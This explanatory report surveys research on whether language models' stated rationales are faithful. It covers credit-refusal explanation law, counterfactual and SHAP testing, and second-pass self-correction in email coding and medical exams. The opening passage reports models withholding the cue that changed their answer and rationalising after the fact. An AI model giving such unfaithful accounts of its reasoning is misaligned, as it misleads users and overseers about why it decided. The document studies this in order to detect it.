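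- **Withholding:** a cue changes the answer, but neither the reasoning nor the explanation mentions it.

In cases where a cue or a change of setting had already altered the model's answer, the rate of self-disagreement was above 30% in the two smallest models, which have 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters. The rate across all outputs would be lower. Post-hoc rationalisation was widespread in all eight models. Another language model made these judgements.

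Of these three, only self-disagreement has to involve two different answers, and a user who can't see the hidden reasoning might miss the difference. In the other two, the explanation can fully support the answer, as can Cox and colleagues' confabulations and the false reason for leaving out Einstein. A second pass that checks whether the explanation fits the answer would approve all of these explanations.

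A rationale can be unfaithful even when everything in it is true. In the example of the five runners, the arithmetic was correct and supported the answer. But if the probe's reading is right, the model had settled on that answer before it did the arithmetic. To detect this, a researcher would have to intervene, for instance by changing a factor the rationale names and checking whether the label changes, because comparing the rationale with the label could not reveal it.

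## Credit refusals: whether the stated reasons moved the decision

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that their debts were too high. The applicant may spend a year paying them off before trying again. If the refusal depended on something else, such as a recent change of address, the second application could fail too.

In the US and the EU, many people who are refused credit have a legal right to know the reasons that actually affected the decision. A model's explanation can be consistent with the refusal and still give the wrong reason, so checking it for contradictions can't show that a lender has complied with the law.

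### The reasons a US lender must give

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending. It entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards.

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason can be as short as "length of residence", and the lender need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. However, a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as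 the age of a car.

Ticking the nearest reason on a standard form is not enough either. Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons when a lender uses a points system. Both pick out the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. If a person made the decision, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that this person reviewed. If an application goes through both a points system and a personal review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

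The CFPB had also issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. One of them, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), allowed a lender to rely on the checklist in the sample forms only if the ticked reasons were specific and were the principal ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB will not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

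The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect this duty. Enforcement may be weaker, because the CFPB announced in the same 2025 notice that it would limit enforcement to what statutes require.

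Other US rules are still developing. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the campaign group Better Markets has criticised another bank regulator's AI guidance for ignoring the risk that algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose file contains an error, but a full list of the data does not show which items mattered.

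### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the leading EU case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the score alone did not explain the refusal.

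The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. It interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data the system used and how.

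Giving the customer the algorithm does not meet this standard. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

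Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even if a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions.

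Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but not Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also states that the general date of 2 August has not changed.

The practical effect of Article 86 on lenders is less certain. The rules that classify credit assessment systems as high-risk have been postponed until 2 December 2027. Under another amended article, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to its existing system.

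### Whether a model-written rationale could qualify

A lender might use a conventional points system to make the decision and a language model only to write the refusal letter. The lender can then give the model the factors with the largest shortfalls and check that the letter lists them. The model's own explanation for the refusal is irrelevant.

The problem is harder if the language model makes the decision directly from the application. It doesn't produce a separate score for each factor, and no person has reviewed the record, so neither of the commentary's descriptions fits well. The model "considered" everything in a loose sense, because the whole application was in its input, but the lender still has to find out which factors were the principal reasons.

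The model's rationale may be false, like some of the explanations that Hao and colleagues collected, so a lender needs other evidence of what moved the decision. Probes of the model's activations might provide some, but a lender that uses a commercial model through an API usually can't access the activations. It can, however, change the application and see whether the decision changes.

### Changing the factor that the rationale names

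This is a counterfactual test, because it asks what the model would have decided if one fact had been different. It has five steps:

1. Note the label and the factor that the rationale names.
2. Copy the application and change only that factor, to a value that the rationale implies would be acceptable.
3. Submit the copy in a new conversation, so that the model cannot see its first decision.
4. Run both versions many times, because a model's answers can vary, and compare how often it refuses.
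5. Repeat the test with factors that the rationale does not name.

In this invented example, a loan applicant spends 42% of their income on debt payments and moved house four months ago. A model refuses the loan and explains that the debt payments are too high. The lender tests two changes, reducing the debt payments to 25% of income and increasing the time at the address to five years.

| Debt payments | Time at address | Refusals in 100 runs |
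|---|---|---|
| 42% of income | 4 months | 80 |
| 25% of income | 4 months | 70 |
| 42% of income | 5 years | 30 |
| 25% of income | 5 years | 10 |

Lowering the debt reduces refusals only from 80 to 70, which could be chance. Changing the time at the address reduces them to 30, so the model usually approves. The rationale doesn't mention time at the address, although it affected the decision most.

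The test can mislead when an applicant has two serious problems. Suppose the model refuses the real application 90 times in 100, 85 times if only the debt or only the address is improved, and 10 times if both are. A lender that tested each change separately might conclude that neither factor mattered, although improving both would get the loan approved 90 times in 100.

### Comparing the rationale with an attribution method

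An attribution method gives each factor a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the best known. It starts from a comparison case and replaces that case's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time. A factor's effect can depend on which others have already been replaced, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

In the first invented example, the comparison case has low debt and a long stay at the address, and the model refuses it 10 times in 100. If the high debt goes in first, refusals rise from 10 to 30. If it goes in after the short stay, they rise from 70 to 80. The two contributions are therefore:

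debt = ½ × [(30 − 10) + (80 − 70)] = 15

address = ½ × [(70 − 10) + (80 − 30)] = 55.

Together, the SHAP values account for the full difference of 70 refusals between the comparison case and the real application. The lender then compares the SHAP ranking of the factors with the rationale, which named debt. SHAP attributes nearly four times as much of the difference to the address as to debt.

SHAP also works better than changing a single factor when an applicant has two serious problems. Each factor adds 75 refusals if it is introduced first and 5 if it is introduced second, so SHAP assigns each the average, 40, and both would belong in the refusal letter.

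The disadvantage is that the number of versions of the application doubles with each added factor. Two factors require four versions, but ten require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and each version may need several runs. SHAP software usually estimates the averages from a sample of versions instead.

### Asking the model what would change its decision

Asking the model for the counterfactual takes less work, and the answer is roughly the information the CJEU suggested giving to applicants. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested whether such answers are right. They had a model make a decision, asked it to revise the input so that its decision would change to a given target, and then had it decide again on the revised input. A revision was valid if it produced the target.

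The experiments tested seven models, now old, on six datasets. DiscrimEval, the closest to lending, contains 70 invented decisions about people, including whether to grant someone a loan. FolkTexts describes people using US census data, and the model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the percentage of revisions that were valid, first in a new conversation and then with the earlier exchange still visible.

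| Model | DiscrimEval, new | DiscrimEval, same | FolkTexts, new | FolkTexts, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 33 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama, 70B | 90 | 77 | 67 | 99 |
| Mistral, 7B | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Mistral, 24B | 84 | 90 | 53 | 99 |
| Gemma, 9B | 37 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, 27B | 84 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | 84 | 66 | 34 | 50 |

The new-conversation figures matter more to an applicant, who will normally reapply without the first exchange in the model's context. On DiscrimEval, five of the seven models gave valid revisions 84% to 90% of the time. If this held for loans, between one in ten and one in six applicants who followed the model's advice exactly would still be refused. But the figures combine loans with other decisions, such as medical treatment, so the rate for loans alone could differ. The smaller Gemma model's results mean little, because it produced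 a usable revision in only 16% of DiscrimEval cases and 0.2% of FolkTexts cases.

The larger Mistral model's validity on FolkTexts rose from 53% to 99% when it could still see the earlier exchange, which included the target answer. A lender that checked the revision in the same conversation would therefore have been far too confident in it.

Even a valid revision may not identify the reason for a decision. On DiscrimEval, valid revisions differed from the original text by an average of 14% to 61%, depending on the model. If a model rewrites a third of an application and then approves it, the lender doesn't know which change mattered.

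An invalid revision doesn't prove that the model hid its reasons, either. On school arithmetic problems, no model's revisions were valid more than 13% of the time in a new conversation. In one case, Llama couldn't do the arithmetic needed to construct the counterfactual. It had to revise a problem about the weight of a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25 pounds, but the correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and Llama itself answered 26.

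*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, comparing counterfactual explanations with extractive ones, in which a model picks out the parts of the input that supposedly led to its label. Both kinds largely agreed with human judgement, but neither fully matched how the models made their decisions. Randl and colleagues describe the extractive explanations as the model's "guess", based on its training data. They also found a way to make counterfactuals more reliable.

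The counterfactuals also sometimes failed to change the label, but this is easy to check. Randl and colleagues had the model generate varied candidates, tested each one and kept those that changed the label. They give a formula for estimating how many tries this takes. As an illustration, if one candidate in three were valid and the tries were independent, eight tries would produce at least one valid counterfactual about 96% of the time. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

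This would give a lender a tested answer about what would have changed the decision, but it would not show that the model's original rationale was faithful. Several counterfactuals may also be valid, and the lender could choose the one that looks best in a letter.

### A larger test on structured records

A loan application is mostly a set of named fields, such as income and length of residence. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied a task with similar inputs, in which a model decides whether two records describe the same thing. Lenders face a version of this task when they check whether a credit file belongs to an applicant.

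In one illustration, the records describe two cameras, a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, and the correct label is "no match". A good attribution should give most weight to the model numbers, and a good counterfactual would change "D850" to "D750" so that the records match.

Teofili and colleagues asked three language models for both kinds of explanation on ten datasets, using three styles of prompt. One only described the task, another included ten worked examples, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models had to score how much each field or word contributed to the label. The researchers didn't tell them how to calculate the scores because they wanted to test the explanations models give on their own, not how well models follow a procedure.

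Teofili and colleagues tested the attributions by masking high-scoring features and checking whether the model's performance fell. They tested the counterfactuals by checking whether the suggested change reversed the label. The explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the high-scoring features often differed from those identified by the counterfactual evidence. Established methods that repeatedly alter the records and query the model were significantly more trustworthy, but the researchers judged that they required too much computation to use with large language models.

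Their solution, Ellmer, uses the model's explanation to decide which changes to test first. Its explanations were about as good as those from established methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost. Ellmer and the method in *Mind the Gap* both treat the model's explanation as a suggestion that still needs testing. A lender could likewise test the model's rationale and base the refusal letter on the results.

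Teofili and colleagues also point out that a faithful explanation can describe a wrong decision. If the lender in the invented example told the applicant that having only four months at the address had led to the refusal, the explanation would be accurate, and the applicant could argue that this is a poor reason to refuse a loan. They couldn't make that argument if the letter mentioned only debt.

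### Unnatural applications and conflicting attributions

Changing one field can produce an application that no real person would submit. If a lender lowers the total debt but leaves the monthly payments unchanged, the model may refuse because the figures are inconsistent. If the lender deletes the debt instead, the model may treat the application as incomplete. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues note that keeping altered inputs realistic is difficult even for simpler models.

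CERTA, one of the established methods that Teofili and colleagues tested, copies values from other records in the dataset, so each value is realistic but the combination may not be. For example, a 22-year-old applicant could end up with another applicant's 30 years of work experience.

Changing one field may not show whether it mattered if the model can infer the same information from another. For example, a model might infer a low income from the applicant's job title, so raising the stated income might have little effect even if income was the real reason for the refusal. Changing both fields would be a better test, but it could not separate the effect of income from any other effect of the job title.

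Attribution methods can also disagree with one another because they measure different things. CERTA counts how often changes to a field reverse the label. LEMON, another method in the same study, alters many fields and fits a linear formula to the model's answers. SHAP averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be added.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal, even within one method. For points systems, Regulation B's commentary accepts comparing an applicant with either those who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for debt and 5 for time at the address. Applicants who only just passed average 25 and 12, so the shortfalls are 15 and 7, and debt is the main reason. All applicants average 16 and 14, so the shortfalls are 6 and 9, and time at the address is the main reason. A letter listing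 both factors would be the same under either calculation, but a rationale naming only debt would match only the first.

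## Coding project emails: a second pass that removes wrong labels

A lender can test a rationale by changing the application and running the model again. Each test takes many runs, which is impractical for researchers who want to label thousands of texts. They can check a label with fewer runs by giving the rationale, the text and the label's definition to a second model call. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, tried this on emails about open-source software. In the sample they checked by hand, the second call removed about three quarters of the wrong labels, along with a few right ones.

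### The emails and the first call

The Apache Software Foundation supports open-source software projects. New projects go through a probationary period, and senior members then discuss by email whether each project has succeeded. Dunivin and colleagues wanted to know which criteria the members used to justify their views. They defined six categories, which social scientists call codes, from 16 interviews. The codes cover the health of a project's community, the role of companies, fit with Apache's culture, compliance with its policies, the quality of mentoring, and the software's technical and market appeal.

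GPT-4o, now an old model, read each of 3,149 emails six times, once for each code. Each prompt asked for a yes/no label and a short rationale. The code definitions included exclusions. For example, Mentor Engagement did not cover emails that mentioned a mentor's opinion without describing the quality of the mentoring.

In the first test, two experts labelled 120 emails, and the model's F1 against their labels was encouraging, ranging from 0.74 to 1.00 depending on the code. But some of these scores were based on very few emails. The published rates imply that only about eight of the 120 should have had the Mentor Engagement label, and that the model found seven of them.

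### Errors among the positive labels

The model applied several codes more often across the full collection than the researchers expected from the test, so one researcher audited 360 positive labels, 60 chosen at random for each code. The table shows the share of labels that were wrong and the two kinds of error, which sometimes occurred in the same label.

| Code | Wrong labels | Misread definition | Discussion of the criterion |
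|---|---|---|---|
| Community Vitality | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Corporate Involvement | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Cultural Alignment | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Mentor Engagement | 53% | 52% | 7% |
| Policy Compliance | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Technical and Market | 47% | 45% | 3% |

Dunivin and colleagues call the figures in the first column false-positive rates and report a range of 8% to 54%, although 32 wrong labels out of 60 is 53%. Each figure is the share of positive labels that were wrong, so precision for Mentor Engagement was 47%.

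In the first kind of error, the model applied a code to something the code's definition did not cover. In the second, it applied a code when the email's author was debating a criterion rather than using it to judge the project. For instance, "this project has broken our release rules" uses the policy criterion, while "do our rules really require a release every year?" only discusses it.

The researchers realised only after the audit how common the second error was. They then tightened the rule for human coders and changed some of their reference labels, so they partly judged the first call by a rule that was not in its prompt. The auditor had also read the model's rationales, which Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the audit.

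### The second prompt

Dunivin and colleagues ran the second call on the four codes with the most errors. They again used GPT-4o and gave it the code's definition, the email and the first rationale. In the prompt, they told the model to act as an expert reviewer of another AI's decision and described the two kinds of error. They asked for a short analysis and then a verdict on whether the original label was correct.

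An email can contain several reasons for applying a code, so the second call was supposed to remove a label only if none of the reasons in the rationale was valid. But the model tended to reject a label after finding one invalid reason. The researchers replaced a rigid decision tree with simpler instructions and restated the rule, calling it critically important, but the model still broke it sometimes.

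For two codes, they also added notes about specific mistakes. For Mentor Engagement, they told the model to be suspicious when an author claimed to be a mentor without linking this to the state of the project, and noted that the length of a mentorship does not show its quality.

Dunivin and colleagues don't print a corrected email, but an invented one can show how the prompt works. A member writes, "I have mentored this project for two years. Its releases are in order, so I support graduation." The first call applies the label Mentor Engagement because two years of mentoring shows sustained involvement. The second call removes it because the email does not describe the quality of the mentoring, and the length of the mentoring is not enough. The second call would have kept the label if the member had added that the other mentors answered every licensing question within a day.

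The first label and rationale agree in this example, so the second call finds the mistake only by comparing the rationale with the definition.

### How many wrong labels it removed

The published rates for the audited emails imply the following counts.

| Code | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 73% | 91% |
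| Mentor Engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 47% | 81% |
| Policy Compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 80% | 91% |
| Technical and Market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 53% | 81% |
| All four | 67 of 88 | 12 of 152 | 63% | 87% |

Among these positive labels, the correction rate was 76% and the overturn rate was 8%. But Dunivin and colleagues had used the same audit to find the errors the prompt describes, so the prompt might work less well on new emails.

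They also estimated F1 for the whole process, using 150 randomly chosen emails and adding audited emails to get a steadier estimate of precision. F1 rose by 0.04 for Policy Compliance (from 0.83 to 0.87), 0.05 for Cultural Alignment, 0.18 for Technical and Market, and 0.25 for Mentor Engagement (from 0.55 to 0.79, with the gain calculated before rounding).

### The limits of reviewing only positive labels

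The second call reviewed only the emails that the first call had labelled positive. This saved money, because only 15% of the first labels were positive. It also focused the review where errors were common, since a positive label is much more likely to be wrong than a negative one when few emails fit a code. But the second call could not recover emails that the first had missed, so it could raise precision but not recall.

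Suppose 150 items should have a certain label. The first pass gives it to 100 of them, along with 100 items that shouldn't have it. The second pass keeps 90 of the correct labels and 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/150 = 0.67 | 0.57 |
| After the second pass | 90/120 = 0.75 | 90/150 = 0.60 | 0.67 |

F1 rises because precision improves by more than recall falls. Removing a batch of labels raises F1 only if the share of correct labels in the batch is less than half the current F1. Here the current F1 was 0.57, so the threshold was about 29%, and only 10 of the 80 removed labels (12.5%) were correct. A perfect second pass would keep all 100 correct labels and remove every wrong one, but F1 would still reach only 0.80 because the first pass missed another 50 true items.

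This limit casts doubt on the two largest gains in the email study. In the random sample, 6 of the 150 emails should have had the Mentor Engagement label. The model applied it to 7 emails before the second pass and 5 after. Given the F1 scores of 0.55 before and 0.79 after, these counts imply that recall rose from about 0.60 to 0.72. Recall cannot rise if the second pass can only remove labels. The figures for Technical and Market have the same problem.

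The likely cause is that the calculation combines the number of flagged emails in a small random sample with a separate estimate of precision. If the second call had removed right and wrong labels at the rates found in the audit, F1 for Mentor Engagement would have risen only from 0.55 to about 0.58. The true gain could be larger, because it depends on how many emails the first call missed, and the sample had too few emails that should have had the label (six) to estimate that. The evidence for the improvement in precision is stronger.

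Dunivin and colleagues recommend writing the first prompt to apply the code generously, so that it misses fewer items, and relying on the second to remove the extra wrong labels. If the code applies to many items, they advise checking a sample of negative labels too. If that sample contains many errors, a second call can review the negatives under the opposite rule and add the label if it finds any valid reason in the text.

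### Self-reflection or human correction

Dunivin and colleagues describe their method as a narrow form of self-reflection. The same model reviewed its own work, although the prompt attributed it to another AI. But people had found the errors, sorted them into two kinds and written the instructions for detecting them. Much of the correction was therefore human judgement, applied through the second prompt to every positive label for the four codes.

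Several features of the second call could explain why it worked. It only had to decide whether the stated reasons justified one label. The rationale also pointed to the part of the email that the first call had cited, and the prompt described mistakes the model was known to make. Dunivin and colleagues credit the notes on specific codes in particular, but they did not test a generic request to check the label. They also did not try adding the new instructions to the first prompt, which might have prevented some of the errors without a second call.

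*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also reported good results, without using a list of known errors. Three older models sorted what tutors wrote in online maths lessons into 11 categories, such as giving a hint or praising the student. Each model then rechecked all its labels against the same category definitions. Average agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.32 to 0.64. When a different model did the rechecking, it rose only to 0.44.

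The gain may be this large partly because the first pass was unusually weak. To create the reference labels, a researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the transcripts, and an outside reviewer settled their disagreements. The published figures imply that Gemini's original labels matched the reference in about 88% of cases. But when Gemini labelled the transcripts again for the experiment, its agreement with the reference before rechecking was low, like that of the other two models.

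### Errors that better prompts do not fix

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found much lower correction rates. Nine models, now old, labelled posts from five collections as toxic, hateful or offensive. The first prompt only named the category, and later prompts added a definition, labelled examples or both. The later prompts corrected only 34.8% of the first errors, a share the paper calls the rescue rate.

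The models also stated their confidence in each label. The rescue rate was highest, at 51.8%, for errors with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, and fell to 20.8% when confidence was above 90%. A system that sent only low-confidence labels for review would therefore miss the errors that were hardest to correct.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary for general readers by the same researchers, describes the 34.8% as the share of mistakes that an improved prompt fixed. However, five of the later prompts used definitions borrowed from other collections. For instance, a model might have to find general insults using a definition of hate speech that excludes them. The figure therefore combines results from better instructions and deliberately unsuitable ones, so it does not show how often a good definition alone would fix an error.

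A smaller experiment comes closer to testing self-reflection. Casanova and colleagues took posts that six of the models had labelled wrongly and tried to correct each label in three steps, showing the model its earlier answers and confidence each time. Giving the model labelled examples corrected 7.5% of the errors. Adding the right definition brought the total to 16.3%, and asking the model to reconsider brought it to 18.7%. Together, the three steps corrected only 8.5% of high-confidence errors. The experiment included only wrong labels, so it could not show how many correct labels the same steps would have made wrong.

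These rates are hard to compare directly with the 76% in the email study. The first email prompt already contained a detailed definition, and the second call reviewed only positive labels, while the Caltech errors also included toxic posts that the models had missed. The Caltech models also wrote no rationale for a later call to inspect, and their later prompts did not describe the mistakes that people had found in the first labels. The contrast fits the idea that such descriptions help, but to test this idea, a study would have to give the same model generic and specific instructions for the same labels.

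### Evidence on repairing contradictions

None of these studies separates contradictory outputs from other errors. Apparently no published study has collected labels that contradict their own rationales and measured how many a second pass corrects, though several come close.

Jin and Chen counted contradictions in code review and tested a way to correct wrong verdicts. GPT-4o contradicted its own rationale 61 times, and in 93% of these cases it rejected a program despite giving reasons to approve it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 147 times, but in 88% of these cases it approved a program despite giving reasons to reject it.

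Jin and Chen's remedy applied only when a model rejected a program and proposed a fix. Software then ran the original and fixed versions through a set of tests, and generally changed the verdict to approval if the original passed. On one set of problems, this reduced the average share of correct programs that the models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. Jin and Chen do not report how many of the contradictory verdicts it corrected. It could not have corrected most of Gemini's, because they were approvals and the software checked only rejections. The email review was also limited to one label, so it could not correct errors in the other.

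In some tasks, looking for contradictions would reveal few errors to correct. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read breast scans and found a wrong answer with correct reasoning in fewer than 5% of cases for every model and task. In one case, a model correctly classified a scan as needing further imaging, but its rationale described the breast as normal, so changing the answer to match the rationale would have made it wrong.

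A model asked again in a new conversation can sometimes recognise a conflict that it left out of its first verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined models that judge whether evidence supports a claim and may answer that the evidence is mixed. When these models gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, they had usually listed the opposing evidence just beforehand, though two open models did so less often (in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37). When asked about the same evidence in a new conversation, the models recognised it as mixed in a similar share of cases. A model that recognises mixed evidence may still not correct its verdict, and these results do not give a correction rate.

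Other researchers have tried to prevent contradictions through training. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that after a common form of reinforcement learning, models that reason about images more often gave answers that contradicted their reasoning. *CORA* (2026) rewards such models during training when their reasoning and answer agree. In the paper's examples, the trained model corrects both the answer and the faulty step in its reasoning.

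A direct test of a second pass would need many contradictory outputs and a reliable correct label for each, which could take a lot of work to collect. Even at the highest contradiction rate in *SMARTER*, there were only about 43 examples, and a repair rate based on so few could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

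## Medical exam questions: when a second pass helps and when it adds errors

The successful review of email codes relied on a list of mistakes that people had already found. Without such a list, a system can only give the model a general instruction to check its work. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested this approach on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, where the model's chosen option is like a label and its reasoning is like a rationale. Accuracy rose by about one point on one set and fell or stayed the same on the other two.

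### Repeated review of the same answer

Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. MedQA has 1,273 test questions from US medical licensing exams, and HeadQA has 244 from Spanish exams for medical specialists. PubMedQA has 500 questions about the findings in abstracts of biomedical papers.

The first prompt told the model to act as a board-certified physician, reason step by step and choose an option. The second gave it the question, the answer and the reasoning, and told it to act as a critical reviewer looking for factual errors and logical flaws. The model could return "satisfied", which ended the process, or write new reasoning and a new answer. It then reviewed the new answer in the same way, up to ten times.

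| Questions | Model | Before review | After review | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | about +13 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | about +15 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of questions. Zhan and colleagues do not report how many answers changed in each direction. A net gain of 13 could mean 13 corrections and no new errors, or 60 corrections and 47 new errors. But GPT-4o returned "satisfied" straight away on more than 85% of the questions in each set, so it revised at most about 190 MedQA answers. With a net gain of 13, it can have changed at most about 90 of its roughly 1,120 correct answers to wrong ones, or 8%.

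Further rounds of review added little. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, although GPT-4o-mini's went up and down on MedQA.

The multiple-choice format may have kept the number of changes low. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six older models the same questions with and without a list of options, and let them revise up to five times. With options, the models changed few answers in either direction and rarely corrected a wrong first choice. In free text, they changed more answers. Many of the early changes were corrections, but in later rounds the models changed more and more answers from right to wrong.

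### The accuracy at which a second pass stops helping

Let a again be the accuracy of the first answers, with c the correction rate and o the overturn rate. Adding the answers that stay right to those that become right gives

new accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)c is greater than a × o, which is the same as

c / o > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct to incorrect first answers, which is 2.3 at 70% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 24 at 96%.

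Suppose a second pass corrects 40% of wrong answers and overturns 5% of right ones, so c/o is 8. A model that starts at 70% accuracy gains 8.5 points, reaching 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%. A model that starts at 90% loses half a point, falling to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%. The second pass breaks even at a first accuracy of 88.9%.

But initial accuracy does not explain Zhan and colleagues' results. GPT-4o started at 87.8% on MedQA, so accuracy could rise only if c was more than 7.2 times o, and it rose. On PubMedQA, accuracy fell even though c needed to exceed only 2.4 times o. GPT-4o seems to have distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when reviewing MedQA, though the changes are so small that chance could account for part of the difference.

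Zhan and colleagues suggest that licensing questions take several steps of reasoning, so a second pass over those steps may reveal an inconsistency. Errors on PubMedQA may come from misreading the evidence, which a model could easily do again. They did not test this explanation.

*Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* gives a rare medical example of a model both correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. The study asked five models, now old, 40 questions on subjects such as patient safety and medical ethics, and then asked, "Are you sure?" Four of the models never changed an answer. The fifth, o1-preview, changed 12, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 78%. About three quarters of its changes led to a wrong answer. These figures imply that it corrected about 3 of its 4 wrong answers and changed about 8 of its 36 right answers to wrong ones.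 So c was about 75% and o about 22%, a ratio of 3.4. Its accuracy would have improved only if the ratio had been above 9.

Some studies measure only the corrections. *The doctors of the future* tested three chatbots on andrology (male reproductive medicine) and appears to have asked them to revise only their poor answers. ChatGPT-4o's nine poor answers improved from an average score of 3.37 to 7.37, but this design gives no information about o.

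An older experiment did find that the value of reflection depends on how often the first answers are right. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four answers to each question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to attract false answers, the score on an automatic quality measure rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. When the model saw its four answers again without the criticism, it scored 80.8%, so the criticism seems to have caused the loss.

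The researchers then varied the share of right answers among ten candidates for each HotpotQA question. Criticism stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

### Newer models have fewer errors to correct

Newer models start from much higher accuracy on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam for GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have since overtaken these four. If a model starts at 96%, a second pass that corrects 40% of its errors improves accuracy only if it overturns fewer than 1.7% of the right answers.

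The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li that found weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. If this holds for medical questions, c falls as a rises, and both changes make a second pass less useful.

Software could easily detect some of the errors on the Japanese exam, though. In 31 of the 78 errors that the reviewers classified, the model chose several options when the question allowed only one, and the correct option was always among them. Sending only these answers back to the model could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, because they already count as wrong.

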